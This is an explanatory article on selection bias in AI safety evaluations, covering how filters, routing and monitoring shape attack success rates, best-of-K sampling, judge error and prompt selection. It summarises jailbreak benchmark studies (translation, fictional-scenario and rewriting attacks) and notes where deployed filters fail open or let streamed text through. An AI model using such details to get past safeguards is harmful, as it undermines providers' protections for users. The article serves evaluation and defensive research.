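# Selection effects in model-level and system-level AI safety evaluations

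## Bare models, deployed systems and how their safety is scored

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how readily the model produces something harmful. In one common type for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, evaluators send a set of harmful requests, check the responses, and publish the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. Regulators, customers and other researchers then treat that share as evidence about the product.

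Evaluators can test a bare model or a deployed system. A bare model is the trained model queried without external filters, routing or monitoring. A deployed system is the model together with everything a user's request passes through. A safeguard is any component outside the model that blocks, alters or reroutes a request or an answer. A published rate for either a bare model or a deployed system depends on which requests the evaluators chose, which answers the safeguards removed and which cases dropped out of the count. If any of these factors is related to how harmful the answers are, the published rate differs from the quantity readers want to know, and this difference is a selection effect.

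### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a chat assistant how a certain toxin damages cells. The application first puts its system instructions before the question. These are standing text from the company that runs the assistant, describing what the assistant is for and what it should decline. An input filter, often a smaller AI model trained to classify text, then checks the question. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. That filter sorts text into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity.

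Routing determines which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, a request that sets off a biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. The student might therefore get an answer from a model they did not pick. That model either answers or declines in its own words. An output filter checks the text before the student sees it or while it appears on the screen. Monitoring covers many requests at once. OpenAI can temporarily revoke an account's access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic passes a threshold, and further requests then return an error.

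Products differ in the order of these steps and in what they add. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also lists document retrieval, tool access and the amount of computation spent on each answer among the parts a provider can change without modifying the model. Microsoft offers two further checkpoints for agents, which act through tools such as search or email. One checks the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns.

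A model-level test sends input into this path just before the model and records the text just after it, while a system-level test sends input where the student does and records what reaches the student. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its API (application programming interface, which lets other programs call the model) and report the result under the model's name, although the API may have safeguards too. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure filters content by default but OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on who serves it. Even a bare model needs someone to choose a prompt format and sampling settings, so "bare" only means free of safeguards.

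### What a caller sees when a filter acts

When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the call fails with HTTP error 400 (bad request). When it blocks an answer, the call succeeds with code 200, but the text is usually missing and the `finish_reason` field is set to `content_filter`. If the application streams the answer piece by piece, the answer stops partway and the user keeps the text that arrived before the filter acted. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, also with code 200, and only an error message in another field shows that this happened. A system-level test can therefore include answers that no filter checked.

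Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different convention. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the caller receives a normal response with code 200, no text, and the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the caller has enabled fallback, the response instead contains an answer from a second model and names that model. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the second model for about an hour.

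According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API returns error 400 with the code "safety" whether it blocks the prompt or the answer, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the model wrote something harmful or never received the request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a streamed answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees no text. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks that user's identifier from all later GPT-5 requests.

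Most evaluators collect answers with a script, so these details affect which answers get scored. A script that skips failed calls will drop the prompts that Azure blocked but keep the ones that Anthropic blocked. A script that scores every successful call will sometimes score an empty answer. Monitoring could also affect the results, because hundreds of harmful requests from one account look much like the traffic it is meant to catch. Prompts late in a test could then fail for reasons unrelated to their wording.

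Customers, meaning the companies that build on a provider's model, can also change some of the filters. By default, Azure blocks content of medium or high severity in both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can make that threshold stricter or looser, turn on or off the separate detector for attempts to get round the model's training, and choose a different configuration for a single call. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the four harm filters, wholly or in part. An agent's own settings fully override those of the underlying model, even when the model's filters are stricter.

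Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but customers can turn them on. Customers cannot change the protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. If two teams say only that they tested "Gemini through the API", they may have tested different systems, because their filter settings may differ.

### What each level of testing is good for

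Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without any filter around it. For a developer that releases its weights or worries about their theft, the bare model's behaviour matters most, and a good system-level score is little reassurance. Developers also use bare-model tests to learn how much their safeguards add to the system's safety.

Testing the system is the right way to find out what users can obtain from a product today. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access a system the way its end users do and to reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters in the test environment. The institute acknowledges that the results depend so heavily on context that they are difficult to compare across deployments.

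The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that these two 2026 Anthropic releases are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers on top. A bare-model result therefore applies to both, while a system-level result for one is weak evidence about the other. Bare-model and system-level results can differ widely, on tests of ability as well as tests of harm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests of the earlier Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards, in which accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The article also notes that a score taken without the classifiers is for a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use.

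### Whether the tested system is the one in service

A provider can revise an instruction, a filter or a routing rule and keep the model's name, so a system-level result can go out of date without anyone outside the provider noticing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether a reader can connect a published safety evaluation to the system now being served, using only public documentation. It covered seven model developers and six hosting companies. To pass, a provider's documentation had to give a versioned name for what was evaluated, an identifier in the API showing which version is answering, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows an earlier claim. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

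The audit also includes four small probes of live deployments. They covered answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, different endpoints serving the model DeepSeek V3, different languages within one deployment, and repeated queries with deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the auditors could not say which component was responsible because there was no public link between the served system and an evaluated one.

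Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result in August 2026 with a different sample (nine developers that run their own APIs) and a finer scoring sheet. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic names a fixed, callable version as the one it evaluated, and it receives only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are maxima over several internal versions, including ones with safeguards removed. None of the nine lets an outsider trace an API response back to the corresponding evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions in the API. DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

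Both studies used public documents, so the same companies may keep careful internal records. One rater did the August scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. Still, publicly linking the tested version to the served one seems feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files, so an evaluator can later confirm that the two versions are identical.

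None of the seven developers in the August sample that also run a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. It is therefore unclear how far API results apply to the web page most people use, and Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference directly in *Dual Standards*. They wrote 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics. In one week of October 2025, they put each to Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT (GPT-5), once through the API and once through the web page, and collected 400 answers. Judges then compared the two answers each model gave to each prompt and decided which was more moderated, meaning more filtered, hedged or redirected. The counts below are out of 100 pairs per model; in the remaining pairs, the judge found both answers equally moderated or neither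 moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows lean towards a stricter web page, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web interfaces are consistently more conservative. The size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge. The human annotators, who were co-authors of the study and worked together, found a difference in only ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs. The ten Gemini pairs split 6 to 4, and a fair coin tossed ten times gives a split at least that uneven about three times in four. Claude's verdicts on ChatGPT barely agreed with the humans', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.04, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1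 is perfect agreement.

A fourth judge, a small classifier that labelled each answer separately, marked 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. The gap comes entirely from ChatGPT, for which the classifier marked 86% of web answers and 26% of API answers. For Gemini, it marked more API answers (89%) than web answers (78%).

The design also leaves other explanations open. The study put the same line of instruction in the system-instruction slot on the API but in the user's message on the web. It collected one answer per statement from each interface at default randomness, so we can't tell how often two answers from the same interface would have differed. It also had no harmless statements as a control. The study is decent evidence that the two interfaces are not interchangeable, since answer lengths differed sharply (ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API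 answers), but it is weak evidence of how much stricter the web interface is. More moderation also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a heavily hedged answer can still contain what the user wanted.

### Test sets, judges and the attack success rate

Tests for harmful answers need a test set, a judge and a rule for counting. The test set is a list of requests, each representing a harmful goal such as writing a fraudulent message. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. Singapore AISI considers human judges the most reliable but too slow at scale. Fixed rules handle clear-cut criteria, and a language model can judge open-ended text but may give different verdicts on different runs. Judges make errors and sometimes give no verdict. For example, Lipphardt and colleagues had planned to use Gemini as an additional judge, but it blocked every attempt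 for stated safety reasons.

The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the evaluation records a harmful answer:

attack success rate = goals with a harmful answer ÷ goals in the count

Both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction involve decisions. Suppose an evaluator sends ten harmful requests, one per goal, to a deployed system that streams its answers. The input filter blocks four and returns errors. The model writes refusals to two. The output filter cuts off one answer after several sentences that the judge would call harmful. The other three answers arrive complete, and the judge finds two harmful and one harmless.

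| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful answers, out of all requests | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| The same, plus the broken-off answer | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Complete harmful answers, out of requests that returned no error | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| Complete harmful answers, out of requests that neither filter stopped | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
| Complete harmful answers, out of complete answers that were not refusals | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |

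All five rates come from one run, and an evaluator could publish any of them as the attack success rate. None is the bare model's rate, because the model never received four of the requests. A second system has no filters, and its model declines seven of the same ten requests and answers the other three harmfully. Its rate is 30% on both the first and fourth counts. The filtered system looks safer on the first count, at 20%, but more dangerous on the fourth, at 40%.

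Selection can affect a safety score through the prompts, the answers and the cases counted. Evaluators often pick prompts that are likely to produce failures, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes as testing on a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs. A working filter mostly removes answers that a judge would have called harmful. Errors, timeouts and undecided verdicts can also drop out of the count more often for some kinds of request than for others.

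## What an attack success rate estimates and where selection enters

Depending on the counting rule, the same run can have an attack success rate anywhere from 20% to 67%. To choose a rule, an evaluator has to decide exactly what quantity, in what population, the rate should estimate. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. If a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they smoke, the estimand is the share of smokers in the whole country, and the estimate is the share among the 1,000.

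In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) apply this distinction to attack success rates. They ask when a difference between two rates supports the conclusion that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

### What defines the estimand

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the conditions of the test. The success criterion, which they treat as an oracle that is always right, determines whether an answer to a given request is harmful. The goal distribution describes the target population, meaning which harmful goals matter and how often each one comes up. The conditions cover what the attacker can do, such as the number of attempts, the access to the model and the settings it runs under. The estimand is the probability that a goal drawn at random from the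 distribution leads to an answer that meets the criterion under those conditions. A real evaluation only approximates this probability, using a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution.

On this account, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three, the comparison lacks conceptual coherence because the periods differ. The gap doesn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Similarly, an evaluator who defined a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" could measure the rate of such answers perfectly without measuring harm.

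A flawed prompt list can make an attack success rate invalid, as can a flawed judge. For a large comparison of attacks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate providers' usage policies. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy of the time and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A high rate on such a list is poor evidence that a model is unsafe, because a safe model should answer some of the prompts.

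Papers sometimes use the same name for attack success rates that estimate different quantities. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack prompt achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals. If each of four prompt templates succeeds on a different quarter of the goals, the first rate is 100% and the second is 25%.

### One attempt against 392

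Huang and colleagues (2023) compared their own attack method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the established one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each rate was produced. For the established method, Huang and colleagues generated one answer per goal and passed it to the judge. For their own, they ran the model in 49 configurations and drew eight answers from each, for a total of 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of these, and the goal counted as a success if the judge agreed. So 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers is.

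The size of this advantage follows from a short derivation. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, even though the model and the prompt are the same. Huang and colleagues' method may still be stronger, but we can't tell from the two methods' success rates. A fairer test would also have judged the rival method on its best of 392 answers.

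The formula applies to one goal at a time and gives wrong results when p is an average over goals of different difficulty. Each set of 100 goals below has a one-attempt success rate of 1%.

| Success probability per attempt | One attempt | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 98% |
| 2% for half the goals, 0 for the rest | 1% | 50% |
| 100% for one goal, 0 for the other 99 | 1% | 1% |

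A best-of-K rate thus depends on how vulnerability is spread over the goals, which a one-attempt rate does not reveal. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect when they reran the experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat with 100 prompts and 49 answers per prompt in each configuration. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 in almost all configurations. The best-of-49 rate, however, rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others moved from a probability of practically zero to a small positive one, and 49 attempts are often enough to turn a small probability into a success. (On the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt rate rose more noticeably too.)

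*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for goals of unequal difficulty. It treats each goal's success probability as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of goals for which all N attempts fail shrinks in proportion to N^−α. A small α means that many goals have a success probability close to zero. For any single goal, the probability that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the same contrast in earlier experiments, which had found power laws for solving mathematics problems and for attacks on models.

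Sampling a model repeatedly can produce a high attack success rate even without an attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, to each of the 160 unmodified prompts from Chu and colleagues. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and some of the prompts were harmless. Still, a paper that reports a best-of-50 rate for a new method needs to show that the method does better than sampling 50 answers to the unmodified prompts.

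Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that changing the number of attempts each attack method gets can reverse their ranking. They tested eight methods on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, a method based on fictional scenarios scored 32% with one answer per request, while a method that rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave the fictional method five answers per request and the rewriting method only one search of up to five rounds, the fictional method rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%.

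That second comparison is not fully equal, since the rewriting method lost four of its five starting points along with most of its answers, and it also uses computation for rewriting. But only the number of answers changed when the fictional method rose from 32% to 66%. If every goal had had a 32% chance per attempt, five attempts would have reached about 85%, so the shortfall suggests the goals differed widely in difficulty.

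### Judge error

A judge can call a harmless answer harmful or miss a harmful one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If a is the true attack success probability with one answer per goal, then

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term counts the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems answer harmfully half the time (a = 0.5), and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The table gives the error rates that these figures imply.

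| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

System B looks much more dangerous only because the judge flags its answers more freely. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, even if the evaluator reported it separately for each system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, therefore requires the judge to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) on both systems for a valid comparison. The systems are then ranked correctly if the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, but the measured gap between them is still smaller than the true gap. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as eight.

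Real judges treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Their attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Whether the reported rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains for judges in general. It is too high when harmful answers are rare, because false alarms outnumber missed cases, and too low when they are common, because the reverse is true. With the judge's error rates above, the crossover is at a true rate of 40% for System A and 75% for System B. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through an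 extreme case in which 0.1% of items break a policy. A labeller that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest reports a rate of 0.19%, nearly double the truth. This matters for well-defended systems, whose true rates are low. If the evaluator knows the error rates, a standard correction can remove the bias.

Nguyen and colleagues scored their whole benchmark with three procedures. The first looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. The second used a fine-tuned classifier, and the third used the model Qwen3-30B with a written scoring guide. For attacks that rely on translation into less common languages, the mean success rate over the three models was 96.0% by the first procedure (144 of 150 cases), 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third (4 of 150). These attacks ranked first of the eight by the first two procedures and last by the third.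 Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier gave the fictional-scenario method no successes, while Qwen3-30B gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the benchmark, so they can't tell how much of the disagreement is error and how much comes from different definitions of success. They also did not repeat the full experiment, and Qwen3-30B helped to construct some of the attacks that it later scored. These limitations matter little for a gap of 93 points, but they do affect the smaller differences.

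*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares automated judges with human labels. In one of its two datasets, humans labelled 73 of 330 answers (22.1%) as successful attacks. The best of the six judges, JADES, agreed with the humans on 95.2% of the answers. JailbreakBench's judge agreed on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successes according to the humans. Mu's percentages imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successes. It would have reported a success rate of 25.8%, close to the humans' 22.1%, because its errors partly cancelled out. A nearly correct rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since the errors may not cancel out on another system.

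False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in K answers is 1 − 0.99^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a perfectly safe model would have an attack success rate of about 39.5% with 50 answers per goal, and 98% with 392. They also sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each. With one answer per request, all three procedures had given this model a rate of 0%. With 100 answers, the rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One team member who read the answers informally put it at about 42%. Many goals that looked safe after one refusal probably weren't, but more than half of the 100% rate from refusal phrases came from the judge's errors.

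*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By its counts, the labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps its two percentages). The paper concludes that several other judges do little better than chance. But answers selected because one judge flagged them are likely to be harder to classify than average, so this result does not carry over to ordinary refusals and plainly harmful text. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so the data also cannot show how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

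### An exact definition of selection bias

Let Y be 1 if a request in the target population would draw a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the request is counted and 0 otherwise. Selection bias is the difference, apart from chance, between the share of counted requests that would draw a harmful answer and the same share in the whole target population. It is zero when R and Y are uncorrelated. A sample can therefore be unusual without biasing the rate. For example, a test set with too many short prompts still gives the right rate if prompt length is unrelated to harm.

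The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the error in 2018, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies to health surveys. For a population of N cases, of which n are in the count,

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and R across the population, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 10% would draw a harmful answer, so that σ is 0.3. An evaluator's test set contains 10,000 of these requests, and 2,500 draw harmful answers. The reported rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24.2% to 25.8%. The error is 15 percentage points, and since the square root is about 9.95, ρ is only about 0.05. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation this small as negligible, but here it makes the reported rate more than double the true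 rate. The narrow confidence interval does not reflect this error.

The interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation between one random sample and another. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce selection bias if it comes from the same process. UK Biobank, a health study, invited about nine million people, and around 500,000 joined. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of UK Biobank participants smoked, compared with 19% of the general population.

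Judge error is separate from selection because it affects the labels of requests already in the count. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, criticise Meng's framework for making no allowance for measurement error. An evaluator who uses the judge's verdicts in the formula instead of the true outcomes will attribute the judge's mistakes to selection. Judge error and selection can also bias the estimate in opposite directions and hide each other.

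Confounding, which differs from both, arises when a common cause influences the two things being compared. Suppose a company finds more harmful answers in the traffic of its coding assistant than in that of its general chatbot. If security researchers prefer the coding assistant and also ask riskier questions, the difference may come from the users. Every request is counted and every label may be correct, so each rate can be accurate for that product's users. But the difference in rates doesn't show that the coding assistant handles the same request less safely.

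### Selection on a common effect

Selection can distort not only an overall rate but also the relationship between two features of a prompt. Munafò and colleagues explain this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses that ring the bell, their results are negatively related, because if one coin shows tails, the other must show heads.

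Prompts can show the same effect as the coins. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, 200 in technical language and 800 in plain language. It gives a harmful answer to 10% of each kind. A review queue stores every request in technical language, because the wording triggers a keyword alarm, and every request that got a harmful answer, because a user reports it.

| Kind of request | All requests | Review queue |
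|---|---|---|
| Technical, harmful answer | 20 | 20 |
| Technical, harmless answer | 180 | 180 |
| Plain, harmful answer | 80 | 80 |
| Plain, harmless answer | 720 | 0 |
| Harmful share, technical | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful share, plain | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful share, overall | 10% | 36% |

Wording makes no difference in this example, but an analyst who saw only the queue would conclude that technical wording protects against harmful answers, because the queue leaves out the 720 plain requests with harmless answers. The omission also raises the overall rate of harmful answers from 10% to 36%. The rate for technical requests is correct, since the queue keeps all of them.

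This is Berkson's paradox, named after the statistician who described it in hospital data in 1946. If two unrelated diseases each make a hospital stay more likely, they can appear related among hospital patients. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a 1950s case in which a professor used autopsy records to claim that people with arteriosclerosis had less cancer. Together with the physician Willem van der Linden, the statistician showed with a numerical example that such a pattern could appear in autopsies even if the diseases were unrelated among the living, because the diseases carry different risks of death.

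Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that many biases with different names in epidemiology share this structure. Leaving chance aside, they attribute an association between an exposure and an outcome to one causing the other, to a shared cause, or to restricting the analysis by something they both affect. The second is confounding. For example, carrying matches is associated with lung cancer because smoking leads people to do the first and develop the second. Hernán and colleagues reserve "selection bias" for the third, the restriction to certain values of a common effect. This bias can also arise when a cause of the exposure and a cause of the outcome affect inclusion, even if the exposure and outcome do not affect it directly.

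Randomisation at the start of a study therefore does not prevent selection bias later on. In one of their examples, a treatment has side effects that make patients drop out, and patients with weaker immune systems also drop out more often. Among those who remain, treated patients tend to have stronger immune systems, so the treatment looks helpful even if it has no benefit. The same can happen when an evaluator sends identical prompts to two systems and discards the calls that time out. If one system is slow and harmful answers tend to be long, the slow system loses more of its harmful answers and looks safer.

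Hernán and colleagues' definition of selection bias concerns associations used to estimate causal effects. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that in descriptive work the term traditionally refers to systematic errors in drawing a representative sample. A safety evaluation can have either kind of bias. A single system's attack success rate is descriptive, and a test set full of unusually difficult prompts will distort it even if no systems are compared. A claim that one system or safeguard reduces harm is causal, so Hernán and colleagues' structural definition applies. Both kinds of bias can occur when evaluators choose prompts based on how earlier models answered them.

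### Truncated, censored and missing cases

How much an evaluator can learn about excluded cases depends on what the records keep of them. In a truncated sample, some cases are missing, and even their number may be unknown. A public collection of harmful chatbot answers is truncated because it has no record of the conversations that went well. The review queue above would also be truncated if the company deleted every request it did not store there.

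A censored case stays in the records with partial information about its outcome. If an evaluator stops after 50 failed attempts at a goal, the number of attempts needed for a first success is unknown but greater than 50. Similarly, if an output filter cuts off an answer, the evaluator can judge only the text before the cut. Epidemiologists also use "censored" more loosely. Hernán and colleagues apply it to any patient who leaves the study and whose outcome nobody can then observe.

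An outcome is missing when the evaluator knows about the case but could not observe or judge the outcome at all, for example because the prompt returned an error or the judge refused to assess the answer. Mu based five of the six judges on a model without safety training, partly to avoid such refusals.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests, judges 60 answers, finds 12 harmful and has no outcome for the other 40. The answered-only rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. If the estimand is the share of all 100 requests for which the model wrote something harmful, the true figure must lie between 12% (none of the 40) and 52% (all of them). If the 40 requests were missing from the records, the evaluator would still calculate a rate of 20% but could not set these limits. Munafò and colleagues note a related difficulty in their simulation of UK Biobank, where they had no data on the people who did not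 take part. Statisticians often fill in missing values from other information about a case, but they cannot do this when they have none. An evaluator should therefore log every request sent, including those that fail, so that the lost cases are missing outcomes rather than a truncated part of the sample.

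## Prompts chosen for how earlier models answered them

A complete log keeps a test from losing cases while it runs, but it can't correct for how evaluators chose the prompts beforehand. Evaluators can sample prompts from a stated population, such as last month's conversations with a chatbot, or choose them by topic, for instance by writing fifty requests about fraud. They can also choose by outcome, keeping the prompts that some model has already answered badly. A screening model is one whose answers evaluators use to select prompts for a test set.

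A random sample has the same mix of requests as its population, apart from chance. Choosing prompts by topic, or by another feature of the prompt itself, changes the mix, so the measured rate may be far from the rate in ordinary use, but the selection does not depend on how any model behaves. One test in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) started from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harm, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. Those conversations are much more toxic than average, but the classifier scored what the user wrote, not how a model answered.

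Choosing prompts by how earlier models answered them makes the list depend on which models were used. A different screening model would have produced a list with more prompts that it answers badly. Benchmark makers often accept this to get prompts that are hard enough to be informative. The industry consortium MLCommons has also screened seed prompts.

### Keeping the prompts on which one system failed

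Suppose that systems A and B each fail (give a harmful answer) on 20% of prompts. A fails 40% of the time on half of all prompts and never on the other half. The same is true of B, but the half on which B can fail is unrelated to A's. An evaluator sends each of 1,000 prompts to A once, keeps the ones A failed, and then tests both systems on those prompts.

| Who can fail on the prompt | Prompts | Kept after A's first run | A fails on the rerun | B fails |
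|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 250 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 250 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Only B | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 40 |

A fails on 80 of the 200 kept prompts (40%) and B fails on 40 (20%). The two systems are equally safe, but A looks twice as dangerous because all the kept prompts come from A's weak half and only half come from B's weak half.

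A also seems to have improved. It failed on all 200 prompts in the first run, because only prompts it failed were kept, and on 80 in the second. A developer who had adjusted A between the runs might conclude that the adjustment cut failures from 100% to 40%, even if it had no effect. Extreme results are partly due to chance, so cases selected for them tend to give less extreme results when tested again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it in 1886, when he found that the children of unusually tall parents were on average shorter than their parents.

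The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let p be the probability that A fails on a given prompt in one run, and let E[ ] stand for the average over all prompts. A randomly drawn prompt makes A fail in the first run with probability E[p]. If the two runs are independent for any given prompt, it makes A fail in both with probability E[p²]. Dividing the second probability by the first gives A's failure rate on the rerun:

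A's rerun rate = E[p²] ÷ E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) ÷ E[p]

Var(p), the variance of p, measures how much vulnerability differs between prompts. In the example, E[p²] is 0.08 and E[p] is 0.2, so the rerun rate is 0.4. If every prompt had the same 20% chance, the variance would be zero and the rerun rate would fall to 20%. If A always failed on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, the rerun rate would be 100%, with no regression. Real systems lie between these two cases, so only a rerun can show how many of the original failures were due to chance.

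For system B, let q be its probability of failing on the same prompt. The equivalent formula is

B's rate = E[pq] ÷ E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) ÷ E[p]

The covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive if B tends to fail more often on the prompts where A fails more often. In the example it is zero, so B's measured failure rate equals its true rate of 20%. If B were weak on exactly the same prompts as A, both would have a measured failure rate of 40%. The list would then overstate both failure rates but still compare the systems fairly.

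The bias can reverse a ranking. If B failed 60% of the time in its weak half, its true failure rate would be 30%, making it the more dangerous system. But on the list built from A's failures, B would fail 30% of the time and A 40%.

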